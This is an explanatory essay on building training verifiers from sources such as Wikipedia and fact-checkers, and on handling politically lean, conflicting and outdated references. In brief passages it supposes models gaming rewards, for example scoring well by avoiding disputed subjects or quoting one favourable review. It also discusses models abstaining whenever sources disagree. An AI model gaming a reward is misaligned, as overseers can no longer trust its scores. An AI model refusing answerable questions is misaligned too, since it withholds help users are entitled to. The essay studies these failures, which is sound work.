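Fact-checkers do the original research that Wikipedia forbids. They call ministries, trace photographs and request data, then publish a verdict with an explanation. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of an American journalism school called the Poynter Institute, certifies organisations that follow its code of principles. The code requires them to be nonpartisan, disclose their sources, funding and methods, and correct their mistakes. An outside assessor reviews each applicant.

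Certification can help editors judge a newsroom separately from its owner. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated The Daily Caller, a conservative website, but they rate Check Your Fact, a fact-checking site it owns, generally reliable. Their entry on Check Your Fact mentions its certification, its independent newsroom and other publications' use of its work.

Certification covers how an organisation works and doesn't guarantee any particular verdict. Relying on the code, as FactCheckQA does, is a sensible way to choose publishers without judging each one's politics. But two certified organisations can label the same half-truth differently, and the code has no rule for deciding which label should prevail.

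### Does the list lean left?

American conservatives have attacked the list as a political blacklist. According to the radio station WLS-AM, the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, said in a report that Wikipedia "effectively blocks 100% of right-leaning media sources". In *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, published on the group's site, Olohan (2025) accuses Wales of playing this down.

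The 100% figure depends on which outlets count as right-leaning. Editors rate The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph and The Australian as generally reliable, and they have reached no consensus on The American Conservative. They also reject several left-wing outlets, rating AlterNet, The Canary and CounterPunch as generally unreliable and deprecating The Grayzone. But editors could give all these ratings and still judge one side more harshly than the other.

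The best measurement of political lean in Wikipedia is of the sources its articles cite. Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, took 29 million citations from the English edition as of May 2020 and scored the news outlets by the politics of their Facebook followers, from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative. An outlet whose followers are 20% very liberal, 35% liberal, 25% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative would score −0.50. The average across the 4.9 million citations they could score was −0.51, and the liberal lean appeared in every broad subject area.

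One possible explanation is that outlets popular with conservatives are less reliable on average. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that in all six countries with available ratings, Twitter users on the right shared news sites with lower NewsGuard ratings than users on the left did. But the liberal lean remained when Yang and Colavizza controlled for reliability using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

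Reliability ratings may contain political judgments. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), 17 of 20 experts used a site's political alignment to decide whether it was reliable. If the ratings that Yang and Colavizza used were biased against conservative outlets, controlling for them would have hidden some of the lean rather than created it.

So the lean in citations is probably real, though moderate, but it is less clear that it is a fault. The score describes an outlet's followers rather than its articles, and there is little reason to expect accurate reporting to attract a politically balanced following. The study also measured citations rather than the list's ratings, so it can't show whether the list caused the lean.

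A second study, Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), used an automated classifier to judge whether articles mention 1,628 political terms, mostly names, in a positive, neutral or negative way. AllSides' *Wikipedia Is Biased against Conservatives* (2024) reports that the study found more negative language about conservative figures and organisations than about liberal ones. The Signpost (2024) praised Rozado's care in choosing the terms but fairly objected that he hadn't compared the classifier's judgments with those of human raters. The result also can't show whether the negative language comes from biased writing or from neutral reports of bad conduct.

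How much any political slant in Wikipedia affects training depends on what the reward checks. A verifier that checks a politician's birthplace and dates in office would pick up very little of it. A verifier that rewards an answer for covering the same points as the Wikipedia article would also reward the editors' choice of which scandals to mention.

### Who turns up, and in which language

A rating can depend on very few people. The list requires two significant discussions of a source or one formal request for comment, and a discussion on the noticeboard for sources can count as significant with only two participants. The same two editors could therefore be enough if they take part in both discussions. Some ratings are also old. The entry for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, is based on discussions that ended in 2016.

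Critics add that nobody gave the list its authority. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, a hostile article, points out that no panel or commission of editors created it. The list is labeled an information page, not a policy. It links to the discussions behind each rating, so anyone can read the arguments, and any editor can start a new discussion if circumstances change. A bad rating is therefore easier to find and challenge than one inside a company's training program, but an editor still has to notice it and have time to argue.

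The people with time to argue aren't representative of readers. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined the most active editors of 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects. Of the observations with a known location, 67.9% were of editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Small groups of editors dominated discussions more often on the controversial articles. The sample is small and covers people who edit articles, not those who rate sources, but the two groups probably overlap a lot.

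Editors who work in other languages keep their own lists. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, found such lists in 12 editions, only six of which had active maintainers. They compared three of them with the English list:

| Edition | Domains on its list | Share also on the English list |
|---|---|---|
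| English | 1,156 | 100% |
| Chinese | 211 | 17.5% |
| Russian | 60 | 15.0% |
| Swedish | 51 | 54.9% |

The overlap can be low without editors disagreeing, since Russian editors naturally spend their time on Russian websites. But editions also conflict over specific sources. The English edition blacklists the Russian newspaper lenta.ru, which Russian articles often cite. The Chinese edition often cites the website of Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid that English editors deprecated almost unanimously. The Daily Mail, which English editors also deprecated, appears in articles in 181 editions.

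A source's rating depends partly on what other sources are available. English Wikipedia editors decided only narrowly against deprecating China Daily, another Communist Party publication, because they had few other usable sources on Chinese topics. They may cite it with caution for non-political events in China, but they may not treat its omission of a detail as evidence that the detail is false. A verifier that marks claims false because a source omits them would break that rule.

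Poor sources also spread through translation. Baigutanova and colleagues found that sources deprecated or blacklisted in the English edition tended to recur in the same articles in other languages. In the Uzbek edition, translations make up 73% of the articles that cite such a source. A developer who checks a claim against several language editions may therefore be counting the same English citation several times. This is the same copying problem that undermines truth discovery.

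### When a source has copied the encyclopedia

Copying can also be circular. Suppose a Wikipedia editor adds, without a source, that a cellist was born in Lyon. A journalist copies the detail into a profile of the cellist, and another editor then cites the profile as the source for the sentence. The sentence now passes the verifiability test because it cites a reputable newspaper, although nobody ever checked where the cellist was born.

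Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia, sites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. The perennial sources list identifies some of these, including AllMovie, a film database that has republished Wikipedia's content since it changed owners in 2024, and Atlas Obscura, a travel site where many of the user-written place guides cite Wikipedia. A newspaper profile that takes a cellist's birthplace from Wikipedia is harder to identify, because it rarely cites its source. An editor can still detect the circular sourcing by checking the Wikipedia article's history, which shows that the birthplace was there before the profile was published. A verifier that reads only the current article and the profile would miss this and treat them as two sources that agree.

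Language models make circular sourcing easier. A model trained on Wikipedia can repeat one of its unsourced sentences in a news article, and an editor or verifier may then treat that article as support for the sentence. Wikipedia's editors rate the AI-written articles on Gizmodo and The A.V. Club as generally unreliable, although they consider both sites' human-written entertainment coverage generally reliable. They have also deprecated Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

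These ratings work only if editors can tell which articles a machine wrote. Gizmodo usually labelled its own with the byline "Gizmodo Bot", but CNET used "CNET Money Staff", and its use of AI became known only because journalists at other publications exposed it. As models' prose improves, editors who rely on bylines will probably miss more of this text.

### What carries over to training

Several of the editors' rules would work in a verifier, though none of the rewards described so far uses them. A developer could rate sources by subject and period instead of giving each website one grade. The verifier could then accept a CNET phone review from 2018 but not a CNET article on mortgages from 2023. It could also require several good sources for a surprising claim and one for an ordinary claim. For medical claims, it could ignore Healthline, a popular site that Wikipedia's editors blacklisted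 in 2023 because its articles were often wrong, sometimes dangerously so.

Wikipedia's rule on living people would be especially useful. When a reward depends on the share of claims that are supported, a false accusation of fraud lowers the reward no more than a wrong middle name does. Wikipedia's editors treat the accusation as much more urgent, and a developer could do the same by penalizing false accusations more heavily.

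The ban on original research is a worse fit for models, because people want them to draw conclusions. But it exposes a weakness in checking claims one at a time. A model might write that a mayor resigned because of a flood, when one source reports the flood and another the resignation. If the verifier checks only the two events, both pass and the causal link between them goes unchecked.

Verifiability becomes a narrower standard when it is used as a training reward. On Wikipedia, a statement is verifiable if any reliable source supports it, even one in a library or behind a paywall. FActScore counts a statement about a person as correct only if that person's Wikipedia article supports it. Wikipedia's own policy advises against using its articles as sources in this way. Under that policy, editors should follow an article's footnotes and rely on the original sources directly.

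The larger difference is that Wikipedia's rules govern sentences on a page, where readers can see the footnotes and any warning tags. A reward changes what a model tends to write later, often with no source in view. When a verifier reduces a page to a true-or-false label, much of what the editors did to make a sentence acceptable can disappear. These examples are invented:

| What the article contains | What the model gets credit for | What is lost |
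|---|---|---|
| The ADL describes the group as antisemitic. | The group is antisemitic. | Attribution |
| In small studies, some people with diabetes lost weight by fasting. | Fasting helps people with diabetes lose weight. | Qualifiers |
| As of 2019, both female British prime ministers had been Conservatives. | Both female British prime ministers have been Conservatives. | Date |
| A battle killed 4,000 people. On the article's talk page, editors are arguing about the figure. | The battle killed 4,000 people. | Dispute |

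A developer can instruct a verifier to be strict enough to reject the first three shortened claims. Rejecting the ADL claim would match the editors' own rule, which is to attribute the organisation's labels even on subjects where they trust it. The claim about the battle is harder to catch because the model copied the article correctly. The warning is on the talk page, where editors discuss the article, and a verifier given only the article's text has no access to it.

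Developers could also give the verifier the talk page and the edit history, since both are public. A figure that editors have changed six times in a month is probably less settled than one that has stood for ten years, though the edits may only reflect that it is in the news. The verifier could then withhold full credit from an answer that gives a disputed figure without qualification.

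## How should a model be trained to answer when good sources disagree?

When good sources disagree, a model should usually say so, name who holds each view, and indicate how well supported it is. It should give a single answer when the conflict has a simple explanation, such as an outdated page. Developers can train a model to do this only if their labels record the disagreement. If they use a source hierarchy to pick one right answer for every dispute, the model learns to sound certain even when sources disagree.

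Good sources disagree, for example, about whether moderate drinking raises or lowers the risk of death. Healio's *How safe is it to drink alcohol?* (2025) describes two reviews meant to inform the US dietary guidelines. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine concluded, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers had a lower risk of death than people who didn't drink. A report for a federal committee on underage drinking concluded that even low amounts of alcohol increased the risk.

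### How often do search results conflict?

The best-known estimate of how often sources disagree comes from a dataset called QACC. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran Google searches on 1,510 factual questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. Paid workers read up to ten results for each question and found more than one possible answer to about 25% of the questions. For example, the results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested dates in both 2003 and 2011.

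Good sources probably disagree much less often than that. The researchers counted any two different answers as a conflict, even if one result was wrong or answered a slightly different question. They also chose questions that should each have a single correct answer, so the dataset leaves out most real disputes. Only one worker labelled each question, and when a researcher rechecked 50, the researcher and the workers agreed only moderately well on which ones had conflicts.

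Still, the conflicts are hard to resolve with simple rules. At least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of them, so there is often no majority answer to choose. Keeping only results from trusted sites lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 67.3 to 62.0, perhaps because the filter also removed pages that contained the right answer.

### Four ways to answer

A model can respond to conflicting sources in four main ways:

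| Form | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| State one view | Moderate drinking raises the risk of death. | The sources agree, or those that differ are outdated or plainly wrong |
| State one view with attribution | The National Academies concluded that moderate drinking lowers the risk of death. | The user asked about that source, or it is the only good source on the question |
| Report the split | Two reviews for the US government disagree. One found a lower risk of death and the other a higher one. | Informed sources disagree about the current evidence |
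| Abstain | I can't tell from these pages. | None of the sources provides enough evidence for an answer |

A small change to the question can change the right form of answer. If someone asks what the US guidelines say about alcohol, the current edition answers the question, and an older edition with different advice doesn't make that answer disputed. If one page says that alcohol raises the risk of cancer and another says that it lowers the risk of a heart attack, both could be true. Cattan and colleagues want the model to combine compatible answers without presenting them as a debate, but the two reviews' conclusions about death can't be combined this way.

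Abstaining is usually a poor response to disagreement. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that is confidently wrong, because a carefully limited answer is often possible. A model that has read both reviews and says "I don't know" withholds useful information, including the fact that experts disagree.

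Explaining why the sources disagree also helps. A dietitian told Healio that diet, exercise, genetics and medication also affect mortality, which makes alcohol's effect hard to isolate. A reader who knows this can see why two careful reviews might reach opposite conclusions.

### Do models choose the right form?

Cattan and colleagues tested this by giving models their 458 queries along with the search results. A language model then judged whether each answer had the right form for its type of conflict, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. These are the shares of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash that had the right form:

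| Type of query | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the type | Researchers supply the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |

Gemini could summarise a dispute fairly, but it often didn't unless something prompted it to look for a dispute. When it failed, it typically gave only one view or strongly favoured one.

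Asking the model to look for conflicts fixed about 37 of every 100 answers to contested questions, but it also spoiled about 4 of every 100 answers to settled ones. If users ask ten settled questions for every contested one, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Real users may ask an even higher proportion of settled questions, so giving this instruction with every query could make the model worse overall.

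### Picking the right side

A second test, CONFACT, measures whether models can tell which of two conflicting pages to believe. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, many of them from FactCheckQA. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and retrieved ten pages from Google. For 611 claims, GPT-4 found at least one page that supported the claim and one that refuted it. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these and rated each source's credibility from 1 to 5.

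In one example, an Iranian news agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on terrorism. The BBC reported that Pogba called the story "total fake" and planned to sue.

The researchers then gave three open models information about each publisher's record, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check. This raised the models' accuracy by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points when they answered directly. Using credibility scores to choose which passages the models saw made them less accurate, because the most credible pages didn't always contain the relevant evidence.

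The best method scored 80.7% accuracy, only slightly above the 79.5% that a program would score by always answering "no", since that is the correct answer for 486 of the 611 claims. The margin is larger on macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. The best macro-F1 score was 74, while always answering "no" would score about 44.

CONFACT also can't show whether a model handles real disputes well. It leaves out claims that fact-checkers had labelled as having conflicting evidence, and it counts only "yes" or "no" as correct. Four language researchers who were given 20 of the claims were right only about half the time and often answered "unsure". "Unsure" would be a reasonable answer to the question about drinking, but CONFACT counts it as a mistake.

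### Counting the claims that sources dispute

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses a language model to split an answer into atomic claims and compare each one with every document separately. The model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. The main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one other contradicts, so lower is better. A second score is the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim.

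Suppose a model has ten relevant pages. Seven say moderate drinking raises the risk of death, and three say it lowers the risk. The claim "moderate drinking raises the risk of death" counts as conflicted, and its second score is 0.3. FActScore-style checks would count it as supported. The claim "studies disagree about whether moderate drinking raises or lowers the risk of death" should do better, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it, so none of the ten pages should contradict this one.

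The researchers asked three models to write short reports on 100 contested topics. With an ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of the claims were conflicted. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered that share by less than two percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised it for one model.

That may partly be a fault in the measure. If a report says that the National Academies found a lower risk and the other review found a higher one, the program may extract two claims and count both as conflicted, although together they describe the dispute accurately. The researchers raise this possibility themselves. If developers used the score as a reward, this fault would be a serious problem because it would discourage models from attributing claims to their sources. A model could also get a perfect score by avoiding the disputed subject.

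ConflictScore also treats all documents equally, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A brewery's blog could cause a claim to be labeled conflicted just as easily as the National Academies could. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After seeing that several pages contradicted this, it changed to the wrong answer.

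On average, though, feedback about conflicts helped. The researchers had models answer TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions using search results, then told them which of their claims were conflicted and let them answer again. One model, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 82.60% to 85.03% accuracy. Adding a model's ratings of how trustworthy the documents were raised accuracy only to 85.19%, or about one more right answer on a test of roughly 800 questions. This was a small trial with one model, so it provides little evidence about what better trust ratings could do.

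### What a single label teaches

These tests examine models after training. Whether a model learns to express doubt depends on how its training labels represent disputes.

Suppose a model reports the probability *q* that moderate drinking raises the risk of death, and is trained to minimize the squared error, (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". Suppose also that 70% of experts would say "true" and 30% "false". These percentages are invented, since the two reviews weren't a poll.

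If each label comes from an expert chosen at random, the average charge is

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from the experts' disagreement, and no report can avoid it.

Suppose a source hierarchy settles the dispute before training, in favour of the review that found a higher risk. Every label is then 1, so the penalty is (1 − *q*)², which is lowest when *q* is 1.

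| Reported probability | Average charge with a 70/30 split | Charge with a single label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

With the single label, a model that reports 0.7 can lower its penalty by claiming more certainty, even though the experts disagree as much as before. If the hierarchy had favoured the other review, the model would get the lowest penalty by reporting 0.

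The effect depends on whether the model can predict which side the hierarchy will favor. If it can't, it should still hedge. But if the hierarchy is consistent, repeated training on its labels teaches the model to predict them.

Researchers already use this kind of penalty to train language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have a model state an answer and its confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. They prove that the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to match the label and reporting the probability of a match.

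On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. *RL-ARC* (2026), a method from October, still uses the same basic reward.

This is an improvement, but the method calibrates the model to the labels it is trained on. If a hierarchy always labels the claim that moderate drinking raises the risk of death as true, a model that reports 100% confidence in it will count as perfectly calibrated. A developer couldn't detect the overconfidence by testing the model with the same hierarchy.

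### A share of experts is not a probability

Using the experts' split as the label avoids this false certainty, but 70% of experts agreeing with a claim doesn't make it 70% likely to be true. As with the sources in truth discovery, the probability also depends on how accurate the experts are and whether they judge independently.

Suppose a claim seems equally likely to be true or false until ten independent experts, each right 60% of the time, vote seven to three that it is true. Each of the majority's four extra votes multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, which raises them from even to about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. If 100 such experts split 70 to 30, the claim would almost certainly be true.

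But suppose each of the 100 experts simply follows one of the two alcohol reviews. If the reviews are equally reliable, the claim is still only 50% likely to be true, however many experts follow each one.

A model trained on the share of experts who hold each view should say, for example, that about 70% of experts hold a view, not that the view is 70% likely to be true. A verifier can check the first claim against a survey. Many disputes have no such survey, and for those the model would do better to describe the main reviews and their conclusions than to make up a percentage.

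### False certainty and false balance

A model that reports every disagreement would make the opposite mistake, false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines this as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It often comes from a journalist's wish to be fair. Treating both sides equally works for opinions but can mislead readers about facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. Researchers increasingly consider the two mistakes together. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists both false balance and false consensus as forms of bias.

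Models might retreat into false balance when a user doubts the scientific consensus. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models and 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, given to users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models did this. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical.

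On vaccines, however, the same model's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker under strong scepticism. In longer conversations about climate change, it became less firm about basic facts, though it corrected myths more firmly. So developers can't assume that a model that resists pressure on one subject will resist it on another. These models are also much smaller than the leading ones, which may behave differently.

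Search results can also lead a model into false balance. In a sample of failures, Cattan and colleagues found that the model often expressed needless uncertainty or listed several possible answers on questions with no conflict or merely outdated pages.

Neither false certainty nor false balance is a safe default. A flat statement that moderate drinking lowers the risk of death could encourage someone to start drinking, while a falsely balanced answer about a vaccine could lead someone to refuse it. The reward has to depend on whether the question is really disputed, because rewarding any mention of disagreement would encourage false balance, and rewarding a match to a single label encourages false certainty.

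It can be hard to decide whether experts really disagree. Ungar and Swenson (2026) report in *A government-commissioned study found drinking risks. US guidelines didn't feature its findings* that the researchers behind the second alcohol review published their findings independently in June 2026. The researchers reported that risks rise with one drink a day and that no amount of alcohol protects against death. Robert Vincent, the former official who led the project, wrote that the challenges in alcohol policy "are not rooted in scientific uncertainty" and blamed commercial interests. If he is right, telling users that experts are divided would be false balance.

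A "disputed" label still seems right, because the National Academies reached the opposite conclusion after a major review. But the model shouldn't present the views as evenly matched unless the evidence is. It could add that the National Academies had only moderate certainty and that, as Ungar and Swenson report, the other review is consistent with years of earlier research. This approach resembles Wikipedia's rule of due weight.

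### What developers could reward instead

One remedy is to train on the full distribution of people's labels instead of the majority's choice. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, using classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The labels reflected people's disagreements about whether requests were polite, whether one sentence followed from another, and what ambiguous pictures showed. Training on the full distribution brought the classifiers' predictions 32% closer to the human distribution on average, with equal or better accuracy.

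The researchers say the idea still needs testing on models that generate text. Factual disputes also differ from questions of politeness. When people disagree about whether a request is polite, there may be nothing more to discover, whereas moderate drinking either raises the risk of death for a given group or doesn't.

By contrast, training models on single right answers may make them worse at recognising disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how people would differ in judging hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. They compared reasoning models, trained on tasks with one correct answer, with similar models trained on human preferences. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted better in only 18% of comparisons. This fits the squared-error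 calculation, although the two kinds of model differ in other ways.

A related method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give several answers at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to general questions, medical diagnosis and coding. The trained models covered more of the possible answers and were better calibrated across the set of answers. But the alternatives come from the model's own uncertainty and don't show which experts hold which view, so the method would need some further way to report a dispute.

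Developers can also train a model to identify the type of conflict before it answers, as Mishra and colleagues did with four language models. They fine-tuned the models on 862 examples in which the model judges each document, names one of Cattan and colleagues' five conflict types, and then answers or refuses. The models improved most at refusing when the documents didn't contain enough evidence. Their scores for this, on a scale from 0 to 1, were at most 0.43 before training and at least 0.83 afterwards.

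The models improved much less at matching their answers to the type of conflict. They improved in seven of the eight main comparisons, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.13. Even these gains are uncertain, because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people about whether an answer had the right form. A developer who used the same judges to reward a model would train it on the judges' mistakes.

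If training rewarded correct attribution, answers would be easier to check. "The National Academies concluded that moderate drinking lowers the risk of death" is true even if moderate drinking raises that risk, and a verifier can confirm it by reading the review. Mishra and colleagues' examples teach models to cite documents, but by imitation, not with a reward. The researchers plan to use citations as a training signal in later work.

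Such a reward would need safeguards, because a model could earn it by quoting only the review that found a lower risk. The model could also make settled facts sound like opinions by attributing them to a single source, as in "according to NASA, the Earth is round". To prevent both problems, a developer could label each training question as settled or disputed and list the main views for the disputed ones. An answer to a disputed question would get full marks only if it attributed each view correctly, and an answer to a settled question would lose marks for presenting it as a debate. None of these studies has trained a model with this kind of reward.

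## What happens when the reference source is out of date?

When the reference source is out of date, training can penalise a model for true statements and reward it for false ones. The fix depends on what happened. If the world changed, developers need to add a date to the old answer. If researchers overturned a finding, developers have to withdraw the old answer and anything that relied on it. If only the source is behind, they need a newer copy or a source that is updated more often.

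### Changed facts, overturned findings and slow sources

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer is now India. Adding a date is enough to fix this label, because it's still true that China was the most populous country in 2015.

Adding a date to a finding doesn't make it true if it was wrong all along, as when a health agency reverses advice that rested on a mistake. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support, but the paper's conclusion may still be true. The conclusion's label should therefore change from "true" to "unknown", and only new evidence can change it to "false".

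In other cases the correct information is already public, but the source hasn't been updated. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, mentions Wikipedia pages that rely on retracted papers. The developer only needs to compare the page with the journal's retraction notices, and to check again whenever the journal issues new ones.

### How quickly answer keys age

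Jiang and colleagues measured ageing in five widely used tests. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers change over time, then searched Wikipedia, and if necessary Google, for the current answers. By July 2025, many of the answer keys no longer matched:

| Test | Released | Time-sensitive answers that were outdated |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
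| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

These shares cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the share of each whole test is smaller. The BoolQ figure also looks too high. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and it's hard to believe that nearly two-thirds of the time-sensitive answers actually reversed in six years. Some of the mismatches probably come from errors in the search.

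The researchers also counted how often a model gave the current answer but lost the point because the answer key was outdated. Across eight models and five tests, this happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The top figure is doubtful too. It comes from GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where 24.2% of the key's answers were outdated and the model lost points unfairly on 24.1%. That would mean it gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key, although OpenAI had released it a year before the search. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so some of its answers may have matched them only because the same model produced both. Without GPT-4o-mini, the range is 8% to 22%, which is still large compared with the gaps that often separate models on a leaderboard.

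Old documents can also override newer facts that a model has learned. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the old answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, they matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points. A model that receives a passage is usually supposed to use it, so this isn't quite a failure. But a verifier is often a language model too, and it will probably follow an outdated page in the same way, even if it has learned the newer fact.

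### Retracted papers

Thelwall tested whether models can identify retracted papers, using 161 that had attracted a lot of public attention before journals retracted them. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, early enough to appear in the models' training text. Thelwall gave three open models, without web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%.

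When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Asking several models wouldn't help much, since all three missed the same 125 papers. But given the titles and abstracts of valid papers, the models falsely reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 answers.

The models did much better when the text included a warning. Thelwall's comparison set happened to include three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. Three papers are a tiny sample, but the result fits the reasons the models gave for missing other retractions, which were often that nothing in the supplied text indicated one. A developer who stores papers for a verifier should check them against a list of retractions and add a warning to the text of any that have been retracted.

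Deleting the retracted paper may not be enough, because under the binary reward a claim from it would still pass if no remaining page contradicted it. The developer has to keep the retraction notice and tell the verifier to give no credit for claims that depend on the paper.

### Two mathematical answers that changed in autumn 2026

Statements about what mathematicians know can become false, even though mathematical truths don't change. In November 2026, AI systems settled two old questions within two days, which made many statements in good reference works false.

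One question concerned the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*. For larger grids, both combine a huge number of products, and they differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of them. Computers have shortcuts for calculating the determinant. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

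Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

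The other question was how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, or grids of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the history. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 operations, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (*Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, 2021).

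In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Multiplying two matrices that each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes at least 10,000^(9/4)/2, or 500 million, multiplications and divisions.

### How an old page marks the new answer wrong

Imagine a verifier with one stored page from 2024. The page gives 2.371 as the best known upper limit on the exponent and describes the exact value as unknown. A user asks for the exponent, and the model answers that it is exactly 9/4.

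1. A program extracts the claim that the exponent is 9/4.
2. It retrieves the page from 2024.
3. The verifier compares the two. If it looks for support, it finds none. If it looks for contradictions, it will probably find one, because the page describes the value as unknown.
4. The true answer gets no reward, while the answer "nobody knows, but it's at most about 2.371" gets full marks.

The verdict depends on when the developer saved the page:

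| Answer | Page from 2024 | Page from late October 2026 | Page from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value is unknown, and the best known limit is 2.371. | True | False | False |
| The exact value is unknown, and the best known limit is 2.25. | False | True | False |
| The exact value is 2.25. | False | False | True |

"Nobody knows" was right in early November and wrong by the end of the month, so admitting ignorance isn't a safe answer here. Careful wording helps more. "The exponent is at most 2.371" is true in all three columns, because a proved limit stays true after someone finds a lower one. Only the claim that it was the best known limit became outdated.

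Old pages do the most harm when a developer reuses them to train a newer model. A model whose training text ended in 2025 is unlikely to answer 9/4, so the verifier will rarely penalize that answer. But a model trained on the November papers may give the correct answer at first and then learn from the reward to stop giving it.

Truth discovery would also work poorly at first. Thousands of pages describe the two questions as open, and only a handful reported the proofs on 24 November, so an algorithm would have counted the first correct reports as errors.

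### Why a reliable source can be slow

The checks that make a source reliable also take time. Three days after the VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, Zhang (2026) noted in a Chinese news report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, that no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's whole proof by hand. A Wikipedia editor who wanted several high-quality sources for such a surprising claim could reasonably have waited to add it.

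Waiting gained little in this case. Both proofs came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Aaronson considers this a stricter test than journals normally apply. Two personal blogs, Aaronson's and the one where Fortnow writes, published the right answer within a day. A hierarchy that ranks encyclopedias above blogs would have selected the older answer.

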